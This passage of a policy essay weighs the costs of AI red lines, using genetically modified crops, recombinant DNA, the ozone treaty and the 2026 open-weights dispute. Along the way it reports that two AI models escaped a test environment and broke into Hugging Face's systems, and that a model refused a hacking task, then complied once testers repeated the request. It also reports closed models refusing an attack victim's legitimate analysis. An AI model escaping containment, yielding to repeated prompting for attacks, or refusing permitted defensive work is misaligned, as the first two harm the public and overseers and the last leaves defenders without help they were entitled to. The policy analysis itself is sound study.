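Whatever the cause, European field research on genetically engineered crops did not recover. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), a background paper from Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering, reports that companies and institutes submitted more than 250 trial applications in some years of the late 1990s and now submit very few. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) found only 31 trials in the nine European countries that supplied usable data for 2022 and 2023. France has had none since 2013, although no French law forbids them, and French researchers have taken trials to Britain and Argentina. Large German firms moved research centres out of the European Union. Europe's share of global investment in agricultural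 research fell from a third in the mid-1990s to less than a tenth by 2013, according to *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security*. That article blames regulation, but growing investment in other regions would have shrunk Europe's share anyway.

The EU's rules on genetically modified plants have been slow to change. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants, which may contain no foreign DNA, count as genetically modified organisms. The EU has since agreed to exempt plants with minor edits from the full risk assessment, but only from mid-2028, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations*.

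European rules on genetically modified crops discouraged even the research they permitted. A red line on deploying a type of AI system could likewise drive researchers away from developing it. The size of the effect would depend on how much of the market the red line closes. The European moratorium blocked sales of any new genetically modified crop, which is about as broad as a ban on releasing new AI models. A ban on agents that copy themselves without permission should have little effect on research, because it closes no market that a legitimate company wants to enter.

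### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, leading American biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until an international conference could assess the dangers. All scientists observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with rules on containment. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s.

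The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is probably the closest precedent for a worldwide red line on research that scientists respected. The only estimate of how much the restrictions delayed the research is an informed guess by the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee that oversaw the later guidelines. He thinks the guidelines and the Asilomar rules set the research back by two or three years at most. He wrote this in the foreword to the memoir of Don Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health at the time, and he considered the caution reasonable. A biologist who had resented the rules might have given a higher figure. The pause certainly did not end commercial interest, since Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force.

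Walters suspects that the strictness of the 1976 guidelines did less harm than their lack of a clear revision procedure. The text described no way to amend it, so proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to break it. Drafters of AI red lines could avoid this fairly easily by writing a review procedure into the treaty, but the resulting delay of two or three years might be harder to tolerate in a field where AI's share of Google's new code tripled in about two years.

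### Which AI red lines leave room for substitutes

The ozone treaty banned certain chemicals but still allowed the uses they served, such as refrigerating food and cleaning circuit boards. People didn't care which chemicals were used, and refrigeration didn't require the chlorine that caused the harm. Something similar happened with stem cells. Opponents objected to the use of embryos, but doctors were interested in what the cells could do, and by 2007 scientists could make very similar cells from adult skin.

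So the question for an AI red line is whether engineers can separate the danger from what people want. They can for most of the Global Call's examples, at least in principle.

| Red line | What users want | Is there a permitted way to get it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Fast, well-informed decisions | Yes, software that advises a commander |
| AI that passes itself off as human | Cheap, fluent conversation | Yes, a chatbot with a clear label |
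| Unauthorised self-copying | Agents that can handle more work | Yes, copies on approved machines |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Better drugs and vaccines | Mostly, through refusals and access for vetted researchers |
| Systems that people cannot shut down | Powerful, reliable systems | Only if engineers learn to keep such systems under control |
| Recursive self-improvement | Much faster progress in AI | Only in part, with people directing the research |
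| Superintelligence | Discoveries beyond human ability | Perhaps some of them, through specialised systems |

The ban on systems that people cannot shut down looks most like the Montreal Protocol, because it would give every developer a reason to pay for research on control. But the treaty had a major advantage that the ban lacks. Chemists in 1987 knew roughly where to look for substitutes for CFCs, and a report the next year named a dozen candidates. There is no comparable list of methods for controlling very capable AI, so the ban would encourage the search for a method without guaranteeing that one exists.

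Self-improvement is a harder case still, because the dangerous ability is also what the developer wants. Slower progress is a poor substitute for a company that wants rapid progress. Some of its researchers would turn to specialised tools, much as some Chinese companies moved to industrial applications when Beijing regulated generative AI. Those tools might deliver a good part of the medical benefit, but the ozone record gives no basis for estimating how much. The objection that red lines would sacrifice useful innovation is strongest for self-improvement and superintelligence.

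Induced innovation can also defeat a red line. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Like the ozone treaty, it would ban a means to an end, and by Hicks's logic developers would then look for ways to train more capable models with less computation. But a refrigerator that runs on a substitute does no damage to the ozone layer, whereas a superintelligence trained with less computation would be just as dangerous. Because better training methods would make the limit fail sooner, the draft treaty would also restrict research on algorithms.

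The wording of a ban also affects which inventions it rewards. In 1973 the American government banned civil supersonic flight over land, largely because people under test flights disliked the noise and the rattling windows, according to NASA. But the rule, quoted in Dourado (2023), forbids flying faster than the speed of sound, however quietly, so a manufacturer that softened the boom would still have needed special permission to fly. Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Make America Boom Again*, argued for a limit on noise instead. The case is poor evidence of lost innovation, because the American supersonic airliner's backers had cancelled it in 1971, two years before the ban. The Daily Signal's *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* acknowledges this, though it opposes the restriction.

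A red line on AI agents that copy themselves could likewise ban either the copying or the ability to copy. A ban on the copying, like a noise limit, lets a company that invents better containment sell more capable agents, whereas a ban on the ability, like the speed limit, makes the agent illegal however well the company contains it. Banning the behaviour therefore gives companies more reason to invest in safety, provided that inspectors can detect violations before they do serious harm.

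In Dugoua's explanation, the ozone treaty also succeeded because it started small. The first target was a 50 percent cut, which industry expected to be able to meet. Research then made going further less expensive, and governments agreed to the complete ban they had failed to negotiate in 1987. A red line, by definition, holds without exception from its first day. Drafters could still phase one in, for example by first requiring a tested off switch for models that run in the developer's own data centres and extending the rule as engineers learned more. Phasing in makes sense for harms that add up gradually, as damage to the ozone layer did, but much less if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. Halving the number of such systems would still leave some running.

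## How a prohibition can protect those already ahead

A red line could hold back very little innovation worldwide and still help determine which companies and countries stay ahead. Economists have long studied this effect in ordinary regulation. Small firms may pay proportionally more to comply, and leading firms may influence the wording. A rule may also let the leaders keep what it forbids others to acquire, or give them control over tests and equipment that their rivals need.

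### The cost of proving compliance

As an invented example, suppose that every AI company had to spend $20 million a year to show that it had crossed no red line. That would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 20 percent for one earning $100 million. The bill is the same for both because most of the work doesn't depend on sales. Testing a model for the ability to copy itself takes about as long whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

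The prohibition itself mostly burdens the leading companies, because they are near the line and may have to cancel a product. A company that sells software for reading X-rays loses nothing when self-replicating agents become illegal, because it never meant to build one. The duty to prove compliance, however, weighs most on small firms, so a red line is more likely to favour incumbents if most of its cost comes from proving compliance.

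The European privacy law that Vance complained about in Paris is a useful comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent. Firms also stored 26 percent less data, but this raised their production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The more robust finding is that small firms bore the costs, while large ones benefited as the market became more concentrated. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman sees the same pattern in American drug approval and in the 2010 bank reforms, which led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman could be right about this even if such rules do more good than harm.

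A red line allows no exceptions, so its drafters can't let small companies build the forbidden system, but they can exempt them from most of the work of proving compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that governments often use thresholds to spare some firms burdensome compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a threshold based on training computation that would rise over time and affect only a few developers, for whom compliance would be a small part of the cost of building a model. If a company earning $100 million spends $1 billion of its investors' money on a frontier model, a $20 million compliance cost is 2 percent of that budget. Comparing compliance costs with revenue therefore exaggerates the burden on the start-ups most likely to challenge the leaders.

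The difficult case is a small company whose cheap model may have a dangerous ability. Exempting the model may leave a dangerous system outside the red line. If the model isn't exempt, the company may give up, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products. Governments could pay for the tests, since they can easily afford a $20 million bill that would be large for a start-up.

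### When a leader gains from a costly rule

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and it can be profitable even if the rivals survive. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

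They show that such a strategy pays if, at the leader's existing level of sales,

rise in the price the leader can charge > rise in the leader's average cost

Suppose a rule adds $2 to what small AI companies spend on each customer and only 10 cents to what the leader spends. If the small companies' higher costs push the market price up by $1.50, the leader earns an extra $1.40 per customer. But if customers would rather do without AI than pay more, the price can't rise and the leader doesn't get that extra profit.

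A fixed cost like the $20 million helps the leader less directly, because it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. It helps only if it drives small companies out of the market or discourages new ones from entering. Either way, a company's support for a red line that would cost it money doesn't prove it is putting safety before profit.

### Who writes the rule

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape rules to serve their own interests. Some definitions are much broader, such as one quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, almost every law would count as captured.

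The idea comes largely from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought an industry would often prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who then share them. Small details in a rule's wording can also protect an industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Someone drafting an AI red line could hide a similar advantage in the definition of a dangerous system, and the 2026 dispute over open-weight models is partly about whether this is happening.

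AI companies have tried to influence who bears regulatory duties. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others urged the European Union to regulate the firms that build on general-purpose models rather than the firms that make them.

Stigler's theory has not fully held up, though. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of the article, and that some of his evidence can be explained without industry influence. For example, states with long railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, perhaps because trucks endangered fewer people there. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think companies now try to weaken rules considerably more often than they try to use them to keep out competitors.

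Research on AI lobbying also suggests that AI companies more often resist rules than use them against competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, skewed rules or none at all. Another group of researchers examined 100 news stories about AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. A dominant theme was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Interviews and news stories can't show how often lobbying succeeds, however, and a company that wants looser rules can still entrench itself if it obtains an exemption for its existing systems.

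A company's gain from a rule doesn't prove that the company captured it. Moss and Carpenter's book re-examines a supposedly classic case of capture from 1927, when American regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to radio broadcasting. This protected existing stations from competition, but listeners and radio manufacturers supported the decision too. Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes the public worse off than with no rule. On their view, only strong capture justifies scrapping a rule. If a red line prevented a catastrophe, the right response would be to redraft it rather than scrap it, even if the leading laboratories profited greatly from it.

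Control over testing and access may be harder to fix than a prohibition's wording. The people who know most about testing frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, so even honest inspectors will depend on those companies for information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* also suggests selling the newest AI chips only to developers who submit to oversight. That would give developers a strong incentive to comply, but if an official took a year to approve a newcomer, it would go that year without the newest chips. Companies can also control access to their models. When Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected firms, those firms could look for flaws in their own software before other firms could.

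### A model of a capability ceiling

In a simple model with invented numbers, one score measures the capability of a company's best system. The leader scores 100 and the follower 70, and each gains ten points a year until a rule stops it. The model ignores everything except capability.

| Rule | Leader ends at | Follower ends at | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | No limit | No limit | 30, for as long as both improve equally fast |
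| 110 for everyone | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 80 for newcomers, while the leader keeps its 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 80 for newcomers, while the leader may keep improving | No limit | 80 | Above 20 and growing |
| 80 for everyone | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If the common ceiling is 110, the leader has to stop after one year and the follower catches up three years later. If it is 80, the leader has to withdraw its best system at once.

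If both companies reach their limits, the final gap is the leader's limit minus the follower's. A red line therefore closes the gap if the limits are equal and the follower can afford to reach them. It entrenches the leader if the leader's limit is higher, or if the follower runs out of money on the way. Suppose the cost of proving compliance bankrupts the follower at 75. The leader still goes on to 110, so the gap is 35, wider than when the rule began, even though both companies had the same limit.

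If companies may keep their existing AI systems, a ban on training new ones has the same effect as a rule for newcomers only, which few drafters would openly write. Exempting what already exists is called grandfathering, and Carrigan and Coglianese note that any such clause raises newcomers' costs relative to those of existing firms. The best-known example among treaties is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has two classes of state. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also grandfather existing models to some extent, because it would limit new training but leave those models in use.

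A ban on release alone would be unequal in a different way, since the leader could keep using its system internally. Even destroying the system might not remove the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader used a self-improving system to raise its capabilities from 85 to 100 on some scale before states banned such systems. It could delete that system and keep the 15-point gain, while the follower would have to make the same gain more slowly without one.

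The simplest way to avoid all this is to draw the line above anything that exists, so that no existing system has to be grandfathered. That is a reason to agree on red lines early. It doesn't help people who think today's systems are already too dangerous, such as the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill. They would have to make those already ahead give something up, as with the common ceiling of 80.

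Equal capability also doesn't mean equal market power. If both companies score 110 but the leader has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many agents. Its customers may have built their own software around its products, and their use of those products gives it data that the follower lacks. The ceiling removes the leader's advantage in capability, but during the three years when it can't improve its score, it has a reason to build up other advantages by spending the money on more chips and longer contracts. Competition law is better suited to dealing with those advantages than a treaty on dangerous AI.

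### DuPont and the end of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol is a prohibition from which an incumbent stood to gain. DuPont, the American chemical company, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs in the mid-1970s. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that the business was not very profitable by the 1980s. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans had left producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

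DuPont expected the substitutes for CFCs to sell for five to ten times as much. They were difficult to make and required plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so there would be fewer competitors. Buyers would not resist the higher price much, because the coolant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay more while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. In 1986 it publicly supported international limits. Two years later, the head of its CFC division spoke of a "billion-pound market" for alternatives, Dialogue Earth reports.

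The historian Edward Parson disputes the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and used the treaty against its European rivals. In *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (Grist, 2011), he says that DuPont had done no research on alternatives for years and supported something like a freeze on emissions. When negotiators moved towards a 50 percent cut, the industry "screamed bloody murder". Parson traces the story to a 1993 article, apparently co-written by Maxwell, that was based on interviews with executives at a British competitor. The 1997 article is more careful and credits DuPont with only limited progress on substitutes. According to Greenpeace's report *Du Pont*, the company's chairman told American senators as late as 4 March 1988 that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

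So DuPont probably didn't write the prohibition, and it resisted the strict version until that version looked likely to be adopted. It was still well placed to profit. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), it spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest research effort in the industry. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the large producers won together and that small ones, especially in developing countries, were the main losers. Governments had rejected a requirement to license the new technology to them.

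But DuPont gained less than it had hoped, largely because its customers found other solutions. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards without CFCs, or to make boards that needed no cleaning, and world use of the main CFC solvent fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of the big producers' chemicals. By 1996 that technology had 90 percent of the German market for household refrigerators. The American government also taxed windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes with which DuPont had planned to replace up to 40 percent of CFC demand.

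Falkner reports that the German refrigerators made no headway in the United States, largely because health and safety regulations effectively kept them out. Those rules protected the incumbents from a competitor that the ozone treaty did not restrict. According to The Intercept (2018), Chemours, DuPont's successor in the business, later asked the US environmental regulator to help ensure a "level playing field" against natural refrigerants.

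The Montreal Protocol banned CFCs for DuPont as well as for its small competitors, but DuPont could better afford to develop substitutes. A ban on AI systems that people cannot shut down might have a similar effect. The first company to learn how to control very powerful systems could sell them while the ban still kept its competitors from doing so. That company would probably be one of today's leaders, since they have the most money for research. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring companies to share methods of control, but they would then have less commercial reason to look for them.

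## Whether capability bans favour closed laboratories over open-weight developers

A small company can raise money to pay for compliance tests, but money can't give a company control over what people do with copies of its model once it has published the weights. A closed laboratory keeps its model on its own servers, so it can offer a dangerous ability to selected customers and cut off anyone who misuses it. If a capability line gives credit for such controls, a closed laboratory would be allowed to sell access to an ability that an open-weight developer is forbidden to release.

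### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes the controls a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. A closed developer can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban users, improve its safeguards when people find holes in them, and withdraw the model. An open-weight developer permanently loses these options at release. It can still train the model beforehand to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

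When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers repeated the request a few times until it complied. Another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which people retrained models for harmless purposes and damaged the safety training without noticing. Licences do little to prevent misuse either. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects.

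Four of the Global Call's examples show what this means for a red line.

| What the example would prohibit | Closed laboratory | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure | Can comply by giving the agent only to vetted users | Cannot comply, because anyone can download the agent |
| Deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | Can comply through refusals and filters, on a lenient reading | Cannot rely on either, because users can remove them |
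| Developing systems capable of copying themselves without authorisation | Can comply if its network blocks the copying and inspectors give credit for that | Cannot comply, because others will run the model on different networks |
| Developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down | Can switch off its own servers | Can switch off only its own copies |

The bias comes from giving credit for safeguards. A line that forbade any system with the ability, whatever its safeguards, would treat both developers alike, and the closed laboratories would probably reach it first. But it would also forbid harmless products like the online shop's agent. Drafters can permit more useful products by counting safeguards, but each such allowance widens the difference in how the line treats closed and open developers.

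### The dispute of summer 2026

The American dispute over open weights followed a restriction on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide, according to The Next Web. They stayed off for 18 days. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download for free.

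In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

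Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two leading American laboratories were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that developers cannot revoke access or update safeguards after releasing a model's weights, and OpenAI warned against distillation. Critics including Sacks replied that the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, because safety rules might make it harder for the big companies' competitors to release models.

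Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, went further on the All-In podcast. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He argued that calling Chinese models stolen would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, because American companies build on those models. The coding start-up Cursor, for example, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on its own data.

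On 24 July, 77 organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let many outsiders find and fix a model's flaws. Relying on a few closed models, they said, would create a few single points of failure. They admitted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposed prohibition. The number of signatories later reached 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google joined some days late, after coverage had turned to their absence.

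Anthropic did not sign. In a 27 July post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He added that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about criminals. He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In his headline, Masnick accuses the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good".

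That summer, people were arguing about three rules: a ban on Chinese models, a crackdown on distillation, and tests before release. Only the tests resemble a red line on capabilities. Sacks's remark about the dagger concerned where models come from, but a capability line would apply equally to Chinese and American models. His charge of regulatory capture is more relevant, because a company could use a test to keep out competitors from any country.

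Every company with a product to sell had a commercial reason for its position. Anthropic sells access to closed models and had released no open weights at the time. One investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests and leave the rest to laboratories like OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenAI has both open and closed models, which may explain why it warned about open weights and also signed the letter.

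On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Andreessen's investment firm signed the letter too. The think tanks R Street and Brookings have no models to sell, but they make much the same arguments as the signatories. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives can't establish whether bans favour closed laboratories.

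The objection itself has three premises:

1. Open-weight models supply competition, access for researchers and some independence for smaller countries.
2. A capability line would in practice fall on them.
3. Releasing them adds too little risk to justify that.

### What open models supply

AISI tested models on a long simulated attack on a company's network. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but it didn't get as far.

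Open models benefit researchers, who can modify them and study their internals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Some of AISI's own safety research requires access to model weights.

Open models let people in smaller countries build what no large company would sell them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released it. The June shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to want their own copies. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown revealed an American "kill switch", and that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi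 won't commit to a technology that officials in Washington can turn off.

These benefits are real, and a capability red line would preserve most of them. A Māori speech model, for example, can't design a virus, so a ban on models that can would not cover it. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so he and the signatories agree on these cases.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, is a harder case. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The company then used a version of GLM-5.2, which gave it valuable help. The ability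 it needed was close to the one that a red line on cyberattacks would restrict. A closed laboratory can solve this by vetting defenders in advance, but that is little help to a victim who hasn't applied.

Developers also can't easily separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones. A general model that writes and repairs software well will usually be good at finding flaws in it. In August, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He found Amodei's statement ambiguous for that reason. A promise to protect harmless open models would not cover the next good open model if it can hack.

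The first premise is therefore true, but it counts against a capability ban only when a useful model also has the forbidden ability. This overlap is common in computer security but should be rarer in biology, since a coding assistant doesn't need to know much about viruses.

The independence is also less secure than R Street suggests. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, concedes that few organisations can afford to train a frontier model and give it away. R Street notes that Beijing seems to be considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. A country would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but it would have to wait for someone else to release better ones.

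### Who the rules have fallen on so far

The AI Frontiers commentary explains why licensing and liability burden open developers more than closed ones. A closed company controls who uses its model, so it can meet export controls or show a court that it took reasonable care. An open developer may be held liable for what strangers do with a model it no longer controls. Many American state proposals exempt cheap models, but an open model that nears the frontier would suddenly face liabilities that nobody has clearly defined. Some bills in Congress would have allowed open release of frontier models only if they were low-risk.

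The American government did almost the reverse in 2026. In August it presented a framework for the voluntary tests that Trump had ordered in June. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only makers of closed American models with top-level hacking abilities would submit them for testing. The framework was most likely to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that the closed laboratories had not captured this rule.

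Nine days later, the White House was preparing to add powerful open models after all, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Even so, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

The harshest American measure of the summer, the June shutdown, also fell on closed models. The Commerce Department could affect every user of Fable 5 with one order to one company. No official can do that with GLM-5.2, because its users run it on their own machines. Open developers' lack of control over their released models makes it hard for them to comply with rules and for governments to enforce them.

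This record contradicts the claim that safety rules always fall on open models, but it is weak evidence about red lines because the August framework was domestic and voluntary. The objectors are right about the second premise. A prohibition that exempted open weights would be useless, because a developer could escape it by publishing its model. Any effective capability line therefore has to cover open releases, and if it also gives credit for safeguards, it will restrict open releases more than closed ones.

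That doesn't make the rule unfair, though. Someone who leaves explosives in a public place can't comply with a law that requires them to be kept under guard, but few people would call that law biased towards companies with secure storage. Whether the comparison holds for open weights depends on how dangerous they are.

### How much risk a release adds

The third premise depends on how much danger the release adds. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model adds little danger.

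R Street argues, citing Mythos, that a company can restrict a model but not the capability. Within weeks of Mythos's limited release in April 2026, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results from older open models. Aisle ran many of them in parallel instead of relying on one stronger model. Anthropic made a similar argument when the government restricted its own models in June, saying that other companies' models had the same ability.

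The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also seem to believe that nobody can now confine AI's offensive abilities to harmless users, according to Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026).

This is a good argument against restricting a model when several others already have the same ability, but a poor one against restricting the first model to have it. It also assumes that somebody will release the ability regardless of the rule, which would be false if every state enforced the red line. Aisle's result is a bigger problem for supporters of red lines. If many weak models together can do what a strong one does, testing models one at a time would miss that ability.

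Comparing open-weight and closed models by capability alone can also mislead, because two models may be equally good at hacking while only one will hack for a criminal. A closed model that refuses and reports its user adds much less to the danger than an equally capable model that anyone can run in private.

The signatories also argue that defenders need strong models, and Hugging Face's experience supports this. Amodei thinks the balance may be much worse for defenders in biology. In his view, an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take several years even in the best case. Vaccinating a country takes far longer than releasing a software fix, which a company can do overnight.

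The third premise had a rough test in autumn 2026. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of harm and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

Serious security flaws then emerged in widely used software, in a wave that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the earlier judgement but is nervous about it, partly because of an experiment at the research group Epoch AI, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for what the industry now faces. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks,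 for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. One attack was a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it.

Lambert points out that a working exploit is only one step in a crime, because the attacker still has to lure people to the website. The wave of disclosures is also hard to interpret, because each one is a flaw that somebody found and reported, and the count rises when either defenders or attackers work harder. The count also doesn't separate the effects of open and closed models. So far the evidence suggests a damaging increase in hacking risk that societies can survive. The AI Frontiers commentary said in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is now out of date for hacking.

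There has been no comparable test for biology, and objectors and supporters disagree about what to do in the meantime. The commentary would permit open release by default until there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk. Özcan and colleagues reply that without testing before release, people may discover a danger only when it is too late.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a hidden ability that does $1 billion of damage a month. A closed laboratory notices after one month and withdraws the model, so the damage is $1 billion. Copies of an open model keep doing damage until society adapts two years later, by which time the total is $24 billion. For the expected damage to be equal, the open model would have to be 24 times less likely to have the ability. A regulator who can't undo a release should therefore demand more evidence of safety beforehand, even if the two models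 are identical.

Alexander accepts that open weights are dangerous but would still wait to ban them. He thinks AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack will come first, and governments will then panic and ban open models. He admits that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes in time. Waiting has another drawback, since a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave the model the attackers used on thousands of hard drives.

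The third premise is plausible for most open models today and for hacking abilities that others already have. It is weakest for the first release of a model that seriously helps with biological weapons.

### A lag of a few months

The size of the problem also depends on how quickly open models match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

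Open models' lag behind closed ones shrinks abruptly when a new open model appears, then grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag is longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, reports that GLM-5.3 performed like the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January.

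| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |

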